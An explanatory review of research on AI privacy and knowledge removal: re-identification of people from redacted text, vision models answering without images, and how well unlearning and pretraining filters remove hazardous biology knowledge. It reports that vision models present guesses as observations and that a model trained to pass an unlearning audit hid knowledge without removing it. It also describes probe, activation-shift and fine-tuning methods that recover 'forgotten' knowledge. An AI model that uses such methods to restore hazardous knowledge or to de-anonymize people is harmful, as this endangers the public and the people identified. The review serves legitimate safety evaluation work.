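*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 redaction tools on artificial medical conversations, meeting transcripts and chatbot sessions. These featured fictional people whose attributes followed US census data. A person counted as re-identified if a language model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough attributes to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. The table gives the share re-identified.

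| Redaction | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Repeated rewriting, exact list of attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, generic list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The tools hardly helped with the texts in the last column, which contained no names or numbers to delete. Repeated rewriting, in which one language model guesses attributes and another rewords the text to prevent those guesses, worked very well when the researchers supplied the exact list of attributes to hide. With a generic list, it did worse than the average tool on stated details. A designer can therefore redact well when they know which clues to hide, but with real text they seldom do. The percentages do not apply to a random person, because Krčo and colleagues chose profiles that were easy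 to single out.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, removed direct identifiers and asked models to name the person. With web search, the best models succeeded on about 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models succeeded on 15% to 28% without any search. They had already learned enough about those people in training that blocking web access would not have protected them.

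Four protections then went through a test on 143 of the interviews:

| Protection | Average accuracy of 12 model set-ups |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Automatic masking of names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Redacting passages that a trained model marked as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

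After automatic masking, at least one set-up still identified 85.3% of the people. Wen and Li sampled only interviews that at least one set-up had already solved, and everyone in the study had published information about themselves online, so the figure shows only how little masking helps with people who are already identifiable. Masking misses much of the evidence because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name.

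False details worked better, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept their original answer. The instruction lowered accuracy most, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results.

Redaction works better when the identifying information is in a known place. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt faces from head MRI scans. Face-recognition software then matched photographs of 83% of the 84 participants to the right scan. In a separate test, every tool for removing or replacing the face in a scan cut such matches to zero. Preliminary results suggest one of these tools barely changed the measurements needed for radiotherapy. The 83% overstates the everyday risk, because matching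 a photograph to one of 84 scans is much easier than finding an unknown person in a whole population.

### Questions about a missing image

Vision-language models allow a simpler test. A researcher asks a question about an image, withholds the image and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

Models can often infer what was withheld. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about images from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, but withheld the images. At least one model answered correctly on 46% of the questions. They also cite an earlier study of three benchmarks, in which at least one leading model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly without the image.

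The "at least one" measure is generous, because if five models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. Even a single model's score is hard to interpret without the chance level. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten sets of image questions with two to five options, so guessing would score between 50% and 20%. A score of 50% without the image is no better than chance when there are two options, but with five it suggests that the model could work out about 38% of the answers and guessed the rest, since 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 is about 0.5.

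A high score without the image is not evidence of a hidden channel, because the question can be a proxy for the image. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that the best possible model that ignores the image has a training loss only

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

higher than the best model that uses it. This is the information the image adds once the question is known. If 90% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow and the rest are green, a question about a banana's colour leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the image can add no more than that. Training on such questions puts little pressure on a model to use the image at all.

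Supplying the image raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one of the ten domains and by 77 in another. An average over all ten would hide that some of the questions barely test vision.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* using 540 images from existing benchmarks. They kept each image's original question and had a language model write four new ones. Three of these drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth came from the image alone. Without the images, six smaller open-weight models scored about 1% to 9%. On the original questions, the same models scored 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

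Those scores are below chance even for questions with five options, so the models must have been writing their own answers or declining to answer. The question format probably explains part of the contrast with other benchmarks. The rest may come from the choice of questions and models. Singla and colleagues did not run the large commercial models without images, and a stronger model might infer more from the same text.

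For a test of vision to be valid, its designers should run every model on the questions alone and report that score beside the chance level. Free-form answers make lucky guesses rarer. Asking several questions about the same image, as Singla and colleagues did, also helps, because a change in accuracy then can't be due to a change of image. But the reference answers to harder questions are more often wrong. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the reference answers to questions written from the image alone, compared with 12% to 22% for the other new questions.

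A model that answers without an image may also be presenting a guess as an observation. Ordinary training does not correct this because it contains no questions with missing images. Ahmed and colleagues added examples with blank and mismatched images and trained models to decline them. Before this training, models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of such inputs. Afterwards they did so for 3% to 18%, mostly when the wrong image was of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The trained models also sometimes declined valid images, at rates of 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

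### Inferring an unnamed city

In the tests so far, the clues were in the model's input or the model already knew the answer. Clues can also be scattered across the training data, so filtering out every document that states a fact may leave many that imply it.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a language model can combine clues spread across its training documents. The researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short documents per city. Each document gave only the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added to the distances.

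Identifying the unknown city required combining distances from several training documents. Its distance from one known city places it on a circle around that city, a second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third picks one of them. The documents were not in the model's context when it answered, so it had to infer the city either during training or afterwards from what training had left in its weights.

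The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time when asked directly, on average across the five cities. They could also use the answer to choose a typical food of the labelled city, giving the correct option an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it received up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of through fine-tuning and was not allowed to reason step by step.

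Other tasks in the study did not involve geography. In one, each training document showed the result of a coin toss, and the coin came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Comparing the probability each model gave to the 80% answer correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. However, the models' direct answers about the coins were not very accurate, so the evidence had shifted the probabilities they assigned without making their answers reliable.

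The models failed at many of these inferences. Those that predicted distant cities with an average error of 283 kilometres did much worse on nearby ones. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, models could write out simple rules such as "add 14" but struggled with more complex ones. They did poorly when the data mixed two unlabelled functions, though better than chance. *Connecting the Dots* concludes that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, since that would take much more complex reasoning. Its training sets also consisted almost entirely of clues, which in ordinary training data are scattered among unrelated documents.

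*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested a related inference by training GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots but on none of their conversations. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample replies in the model's conversation history, as if it had written them, and asked the model its name.

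GPT-4o recognised itself as Pangolin but did not reliably name the other two chatbots. Examples of vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to answer "Axolotl" than no examples did. GPT-4o was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three names.

Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies, and in *Connecting the Dots* GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both. Current models may well make such inferences more reliably. Neither study tested how far the ability extends to technical knowledge that developers have filtered from ordinary training data.

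## Recovery tests on models that were made to forget

Developers can filter training data only before they train a model. If a finished model contains information it shouldn't, they have to remove it afterwards, a process called unlearning. They also need to do this when people withdraw consent and ask a company to delete their data, which European law entitles them to do. The data to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data the retain set.

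Exact unlearning means discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the retain set. The new model's weights can't depend on the forget set, although it may still be possible to infer some of the forget set's information from the retain set. Retraining a large language model for every request would be far too expensive, so approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's weights to try to make it indistinguishable from a retrained one.

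Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, state this aim formally. Training involves chance, so both the unlearned model $M$ and the retrained model $A$ are random. For every set $T$ of possible models, the two must satisfy

$$e^{-\epsilon}\big(\Pr[A\in T]-\delta\big)\le \Pr[M\in T]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A\in T]+\delta.$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ bring the two closer together, and setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. Approximate methods for large language models generally lack this guarantee, so researchers have to test the results.

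### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The WMDP benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. RMU works in four steps.

1. Choose one layer of the model and draw a random direction $u$ of length 1. Multiply it by a number $c$ to get a fixed target.
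2. Run text from the forget set through the model and measure how far the layer's values are from the target.
3. Run text from the retain set through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart their values are at that layer.
4. Adjust the weights of a few layers to shrink both distances.

If $h(x)$ is the layer's output for text $x$ and $h_0(x)$ is the frozen copy's, the method minimises

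$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x)-cu\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect everything else. Suppose the layer has two values, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 5, so the target is (3, 4). A virology text that produces (6, 0) contributes 9 + 16 = 25 to the first term. Training pushes its values towards (3, 4), and does the same to every other text in the forget set, so the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector whatever the text is about.

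*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) compared the original Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with a released RMU version in which only three layers had changed. Accuracy on 1,273 biology questions from WMDP fell from 65.0% to 30.3%, where guessing gives 25%. But RMU's formula doesn't refer to the facts themselves, so RMU can succeed by scrambling the signal that travels from the question to the later layers, whose weights are unchanged in this version.

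### Why silence is weak evidence

A model that no longer answers a direct question about a fact may still reveal it when asked indirectly. TOFU, a common benchmark, trains a model on facts about invented authors and then tests whether it can be made to forget some of them. One fact to forget was that the father of an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a model unlearned with RMU answered the direct question with gibberish. When asked about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books, it said that he was a civil engineer. Across the benchmark, RMU cut the leak rate on direct questions from 98.3% to 4.0%. On indirect questions, which are vaguer and elicit the fact less often, the rate fell only from 15.6% to 14.6%.

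A single answer to a question is also a small sample. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested a model that had to forget a set of news articles. They used NPO, a method that trains a model to disprefer the forgotten answers. It lowered the model's score on questions about the articles from 63.7 to 41.3. When they sampled 64 answers to each question and looked for the worst leak, the score was still 90.9, compared with 96.4 before unlearning. (Sixty-four tries would also help a model that was only guessing.)

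The paper also proves that a model's output can reveal nothing while its internal values hold the answer. The output layer gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing: scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If the answer is stored along a direction in the last hidden vector that raises all scores equally, the output doesn't depend on it. In general,

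$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $S$ is the sensitive answer, $Z$ the next token, $C$ the text so far and $\mu_S$ the average position along that direction for each answer. Here $\epsilon$ measures how unevenly the scores respond. Training the output layer can bring $\epsilon$ to zero without touching $\mu_S$. The theorem shows only that such hiding is possible, so Reisizadeh and colleagues went on to look for it in real models.

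### Reading answers out of each layer

RMU did well on earlier tests, which used linear probes to choose among multiple-choice answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a stronger read-out that writes whole answers. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's values, using 80% of the forget set's questions for training and the other 20% for testing.

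They applied it to three benchmarks, using a small Llama model for TOFU, Llama 2 for the news articles, and Zephyr for WMDP's biology questions. Together, the tests covered six unlearning methods, including RMU, NPO, and SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO.

On TOFU, models trained with almost every method leaked more from their hidden layers than from their output. For the news articles, several methods nearly eliminated word-for-word repetition in the output, but the read-outs still recovered substantial passages from several layers. Answers to questions about the articles leaked mainly from the final layers. On one question whose answer was 2005, the NPO model answered 2004, while the read-out at layer 28 (the last is layer 31) gave 2005.

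The ranking of methods also changed with the test. On WMDP's original multiple-choice questions, RMU seemed to have removed more knowledge than SimNPO, with 31.2% accuracy against 41.6%. With the free-form read-out, RMU leaked considerably more than SimNPO.

A read-out trained on four-fifths of the forget set may have learned some of the test answers from that training data. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, so a training question that gives an author's genre or nationality could help with a test question about the same author. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not train the same read-outs on a model that had never been trained on the forget set, so it is unknown how much of the recovered text came from the unlearned models.

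### Residual knowledge in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, did include a retrained model. They asked how well a model's internal values show whether a given text belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be the yes-or-no answer, $B$ the original model's values and $U$ the unlearned model's. The information in the original model splits into two parts:

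$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unique}}+I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The unique part is in $B$ but no longer in $U$, so it measures what the model has unlearned. The shared part is in both, and Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge. To estimate it, they trained one linear probe on each model's last hidden layer and required the two probes to make the same predictions. This gives a lower bound on residual knowledge, since better probes might find more.

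These figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality is a standard score for how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained model.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training to do worse on the forget set) | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference (the same, while training normally on the retain set) | 0.62 | 0.32 |
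| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the probes found almost nothing in a model that had never seen the forget set, so they can't have been supplying the information themselves. Forget quality, the output score, is a poor measure of how much knowledge remains in a model. On a Gemma model, RMU had a lower forget quality than NPO (0.56 against 0.73) but less than a third of its residual knowledge.

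Models with more residual knowledge also tended to recover the forgotten material more easily. Across methods, datasets and model sizes, the correlation between residual knowledge and successful recovery by fine-tuning was 0.60 for Llama, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. When recovery instead involved altering internal values while the model ran, the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.56. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data correlated less strongly with recovery in every case. Even a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 leaves at least half of the variation in recovery unexplained.

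Goel and colleagues measured whether items could be identified as part of the forget set, which is different from recovering the facts in them. A model's outputs may show that a question was on the deletion list without revealing the answer. But for someone who asked a hospital to delete their record, being on that list could itself be the information they wanted to keep private.

### Residual knowledge as a ratio

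Hsu and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, which applies to image classifiers. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ from the forget set, and make many slightly altered copies $x'$, each within a distance $\tau$ of the original. Residual knowledge is the ratio

$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model and $a$ the retrained one. If the unlearned model labels 90 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained model 75, the ratio is 1.2. A value above 1 suggests that traces of the image remain. A value below 1 means the unlearned model recognises the image less well than a model that never saw it. Exact unlearning gives 1, but so can two different models that happen to be right equally often.

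The altered copies matter because two models can agree on an image but disagree on a slightly altered copy of it. Hsu and colleagues prove that, unless unlearning is exact, the models have some chance of disagreeing near any given image, and that this chance grows with $\tau$. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge when slightly altered.

Dividing by the retrained model's score is essential here. Hsu and colleagues removed half the images of one class, and the retrained model still labelled 90.5% of them correctly, because it had learned the class from the other half. The model made with gradient ascent got 61% of the removed images wrong, but it had also lost general ability, with 86% accuracy on new images compared with 93% for the retrained model. A designer who expected a forgetful model to fail on the removed images would still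 prefer gradient ascent.

### When the test supplies the answer

Whatever a recovery test adds to a model, such as fine-tuning data, may contain the answer. When Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the news articles, the score for word-for-word repetition rose to 73.2 for one method and 78.9 for another. The original model scored only 56.3 before any unlearning, so the fine-tuning must have taught the models some of the text.

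Sharma and Trivedi isolated this problem with activation stitching. They ran the original Zephyr and an unlearned version on the same question, replaced the unlearned model's activations at one layer with those of the original, called the donor, and then ran the unlearned model's remaining layers. For the model unlearned with RMU, this raised accuracy on the biology questions from about 31% to between 63% and 66%, as high as the original's. It looks as if the unlearned model had kept the knowledge.

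To find out, they gave the donor the same question with its answer options in a different order, so the correct answer had a different letter. The stitched model then chose the correct letter for the donor's version at least 61% of the time and the correct letter for its own version about 12% of the time. The donor had already computed the answer, and the stitched model was outputting it. When they replaced only the values at the last five positions, so that the RMU model processed most of the question itself, accuracy stayed at 30%.

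They then measured what the unlearned models held, this time without a donor. In one test, they trained a linear probe on each model's own values to identify the right option. In another, they shifted the values at a single layer by a fixed amount calculated from the unlearned model alone.

| Model | Unaided accuracy | Probe on its own values | After the fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 67% | – |
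| RMU | 30.3% | 33% | 48.9% |
| ELM (another edit to a few layers) | 24.2% | 32% | 39.4% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 53% | – |

The shift restored about half of what RMU had removed and more than a third of what ELM had removed, without lowering scores on a general-knowledge test. Random shifts of the same size had no effect. One fixed shift can't contain the answers to all 891 questions about the removed material, so the models must have retained some of the knowledge, even though the probe had found almost none of it in the RMU model.

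Scores can also recover because fine-tuning repairs the model in general. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case in which unlearning had severely damaged a model's overall abilities and fine-tuning partly repaired them, without specifically restoring the targeted knowledge. Testing the model on unrelated questions would reveal this, because those scores would rise too.

### A fair baseline

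A model may answer questions about things it never saw, even without help from the test. Kim and colleagues tested a model trained on TOFU's authors except those in the forget set. Its answers to 23.8% of direct questions still revealed information from that set. For instance, when asked how one author's home city of Baku inspired him, the model mentioned the city's rich history and diverse culture, which was close to the answer in the forget set. It had inferred this from the question and from the way TOFU describes its other authors.

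On indirect questions, the model never trained on the authors leaked 3.6% of the time, the original model 15.6% and the RMU model 14.6%, so RMU left about 91% of the original's excess leakage in place. On direct questions, the RMU model leaked far less than the model never trained on the authors. An observer could notice its gibberish and conclude that someone had deleted the subject.

A fair baseline is therefore a model trained in the same way on the retain set alone and then given the same test, including any read-out training, fine-tuning or stitching. Only recovery beyond that baseline is evidence of residual knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes the same comparison for the network's internal values, which unlearning should change in the same way as retraining would.

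Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, build this baseline into a score. They put another model's values into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. Call the fall $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ when the values at layer $l$ come from the retrained model and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ when they come from the unlearned one. For each forgotten fact the score is

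$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}},$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and the sum leaves out layers where the retrained model's values make almost no difference. If a layer's values from the retrained model lower the log-probability by 2.0 and those from the unlearned model by 0.5, the layer counts as 25% erased. The original model's later layers may fill in some of the answer, but they have that opportunity in both runs. The scale behaves sensibly: models that had never seen half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

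Fine-tuning tests should also compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. In the image experiments of Hsu and colleagues, one method came close to retraining on most measures, but its model relearned the forgotten images in a single pass through the data, while the retrained model needed about 17. *UNO* (2025) ran a similar comparison on image generators. On a dataset of faces, every unlearned model recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the retrained one, though results on other data differed sharply.

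The largest test of this kind covers 398 public models unlearned on TOFU by eight methods. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. When a model did not answer with the name, they checked whether it was among the ten words that the model's middle and later layers ranked highest. On a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1, the median model scored 0.69, and 85% scored above the retrained model.

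They then fine-tuned a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They did the same with the retrained model. Models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70) and to recover more (0.35). Among models that had passed the usual output tests, the correlation between score and amount recovered was only 0.18. The scores could not predict which facts would return.

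Some versions of RMU and gradient difference, which also scored near 1 on the scale of Lee and colleagues, recovered 0% and 2.5% of the tested answers. Other versions of the same two methods recovered 70% and 80%. The choice of settings can thus matter more than the choice of method, which may be why the audits rank methods so differently. RMU left the least residual knowledge in the audit by Goel and colleagues, but here its median score was 0.88, while NPO's was 0. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports a small test in which most of the knowledge stayed forgotten. A model retrained on 10 of 20 forgotten questions about one topic answered only one of the other 10.

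Most of these comparisons use invented authors because the baseline then takes little compute. The model learns about the authors in a short round of fine-tuning, which researchers can repeat with the authors left out. For WMDP, the baseline would require retraining Zephyr's underlying model without the hazardous biology, and neither Reisizadeh and colleagues nor Sharma and Trivedi had such a model. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than knowledge that appeared thousands of times in a model's original training.

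### Training against the test

If a read-out can find forgotten knowledge, a natural repair is to train the model until the read-out fails. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method of this kind, called PARS. It repeatedly trains the best read-outs it can at several layers, then adjusts the model to make those read-outs worse:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{k}\,L_{\text{read-out}}(\theta)\Big],$$

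where $k$ is the number of layers with read-outs and the last term is their total error. In both experiments this added about two hours of training.

Song and colleagues found a reason for caution when they trained models to score well on the team's own audit. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back after fine-tuning rose from 28% to 39%. The training had kept the names from showing up in the audit without removing the knowledge.

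A repair should therefore be tested with a method it did not train against. PARS trains against read-outs, so fine-tuning is a reasonable choice. On the news articles, PARS had the lowest score for word-for-word repetition after fine-tuning, at 26.8 compared with 39.5 for the next best method. On TOFU it scored 20.4, the same as plain NPO.

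## Comparisons of models trained with and without the withheld data

Filtering experiments include a model that never saw the withheld data, a baseline that unlearning tests on large models usually lack. Researchers train one model on a full set of documents and another on the same set without the withheld data, keeping the architecture and the amount of training the same. If the two models differ in what they know, or in how fast they learn the withheld data later, the cause is either the difference in training data or chance. Chance is hard to exclude because pretraining is expensive and several of these studies trained each version only once.

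### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without documents about hazardous biology, the knowledge for which WMDP's questions are a proxy. The filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms. About 92% of the main training documents contain fewer than two of the terms and are kept without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, which separates worrying documents from ordinary biology. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

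Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models trained on a little of it twice.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's original questions right, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so the model couldn't compare the options. Guessing gives about 25% on both tests.

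| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (average of four tests) | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model showed no measurable knowledge on the second test. Its better score on the first may partly reflect test-taking tricks that remained after the cleaning.

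O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had withheld. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal values much as RMU does, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

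In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is a small amount of training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions, for example, cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. They answered well when each of 1,000 questions came with a relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the supplied facts harder to use, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to use much more of the withheld information than its test scores suggest.

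Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can develop even when such documents are removed.

### Filtering single tokens

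A document filter must either discard a whole article because of one unwanted paragraph or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled each token instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. In another, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never received it.

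The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, because filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones as they grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with little or no loss in other subjects.

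The factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the model starts, not how much fine-tuning it needs to catch up. Catching up took a small share of the original training at every model size, and that share fell as models grew. Filtering still took more fine-tuning to undo than unlearning did. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

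The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, despite having learned little about medicine. Linear probes separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in these models as in unfiltered ones. This helps a developer who wants a model to decline medical questions. After refusal training, the placeholder model declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model.

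Even a small rise in the labelling error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensates, but it also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with model size could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this possibility as an unsettled question, along with how to filter skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with defensive work.

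### Withholding a single skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how long such a barrier delays a skill. They withheld single skills from models of chess, Othello, molecules written as strings, nested brackets and web text. The models had up to 7 billion parameters. Usually, they left the examples in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In chess, the skill was replying legally to check, which matters in about 7% of positions.

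Models were compared at the same background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill, so that their general progress was equal. When training kept only 10% of the check examples, background loss had to fall a further 0.29 to 0.49 nats (the unit of the loss) before the model replied to check as well as one trained on all of them. This delay was nearly the same for models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters.

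A simple mixture predicts the size of the effect. Let $o_f$ be the odds that a model prefers a legal reply after training on a fraction $f$ of the examples. At equal background loss,

$$o_f = f\,o_1+(1-f)\,o_0.$$

If the fully trained model gives odds of 9 to 1 (90%) and the model trained with no examples gives even odds (50%), the rule predicts that a model trained with 10% of the examples will give odds of $0.1\times 9+0.9\times 1=1.8$ to 1 (64%). The rule predicted the results for chess, and for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter text model, without any fitting. It was less accurate elsewhere and failed badly for one of the bracket skills.

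The term $o_0$ is what a model learns from the rest of the data, and for chess it was substantial. Some models trained only on games without checks. When shown a game's first check, they ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. The remaining data implied much of what the filter had removed, as it did for the models that identified Paris from distances alone. But models that had not trained on replies to check often failed to limit their choice to moves that answered the check. One put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for its fully trained counterpart.

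This shortfall grew as models improved. The odds from a model trained without check examples fell from about 13% of the fully trained model's odds to about 1.4%, which fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has more effect on better models.

Yet the same progress made the skill cheaper to restore. When Marosi and Antal returned the check examples to their most advanced chess models, these needed at most 0.1% to 0.8% of the tokens that a new model needs to reach the same level. (Counting a short warm-up on other positions, the figure was 3% to 7.5%.)

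A trained network might learn any new rule quickly, so the researchers also taught the models a false rule, made by swapping the move labels in a fixed way. New models learned the true and false rules equally fast, but the advanced models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule. Most of what the advanced models had gained, such as knowing where the pieces stand and how they move, therefore helped with this skill in particular.

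To predict the resources needed to restore a skill in a filtered model, Marosi and Antal looked at how well a model trained on all the data performs at the same background loss. If the target is 60% and that model scores 80%, it exceeds the target by about one logit (one unit of the natural logarithm of the odds). Each extra logit reduced the resources needed about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold for molecules. General progress raises the score of the model trained on all the data, so restoring the skill takes fewer and fewer resources even while the filtered model's own score stays low.

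That low score is almost useless as a warning. Among models that scored near the floor, ranking pairs by score gave the correct order of cost 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while ranking them by distance in logits did so 85% of the time. However, an evaluator who has only the filtered model can't calculate that distance.

Removing 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's training data lowered its accuracy at predicting Rust terms from 76% to 52%. With further training, the filtered model closed half of that gap using 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

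Withholding a skill from training was still a stronger barrier than removing it afterward. Chess models that had never trained on check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models from which the researchers had removed the skill, though the advantage was small or absent in web text. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* may have stopped too soon to overcome the model's resistance. It used 300 million tokens, or 0.055% of the original training, while the Rust model's recovery took fine-tuning equal to as much as 13% of its original training.

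### Protein models

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

Filtering again hurt the larger models more. On a test of how well models rank the effects of mutations, the unfiltered model's rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. Removing some virus families mostly harmed predictions for those families alone, so the remaining data also seemed to be a poor substitute for what was removed.

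Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost under $80 even for the largest model. Much of the relevant protein data is public, so data scarcity offers less protection here than O'Brien and colleagues count on for text.

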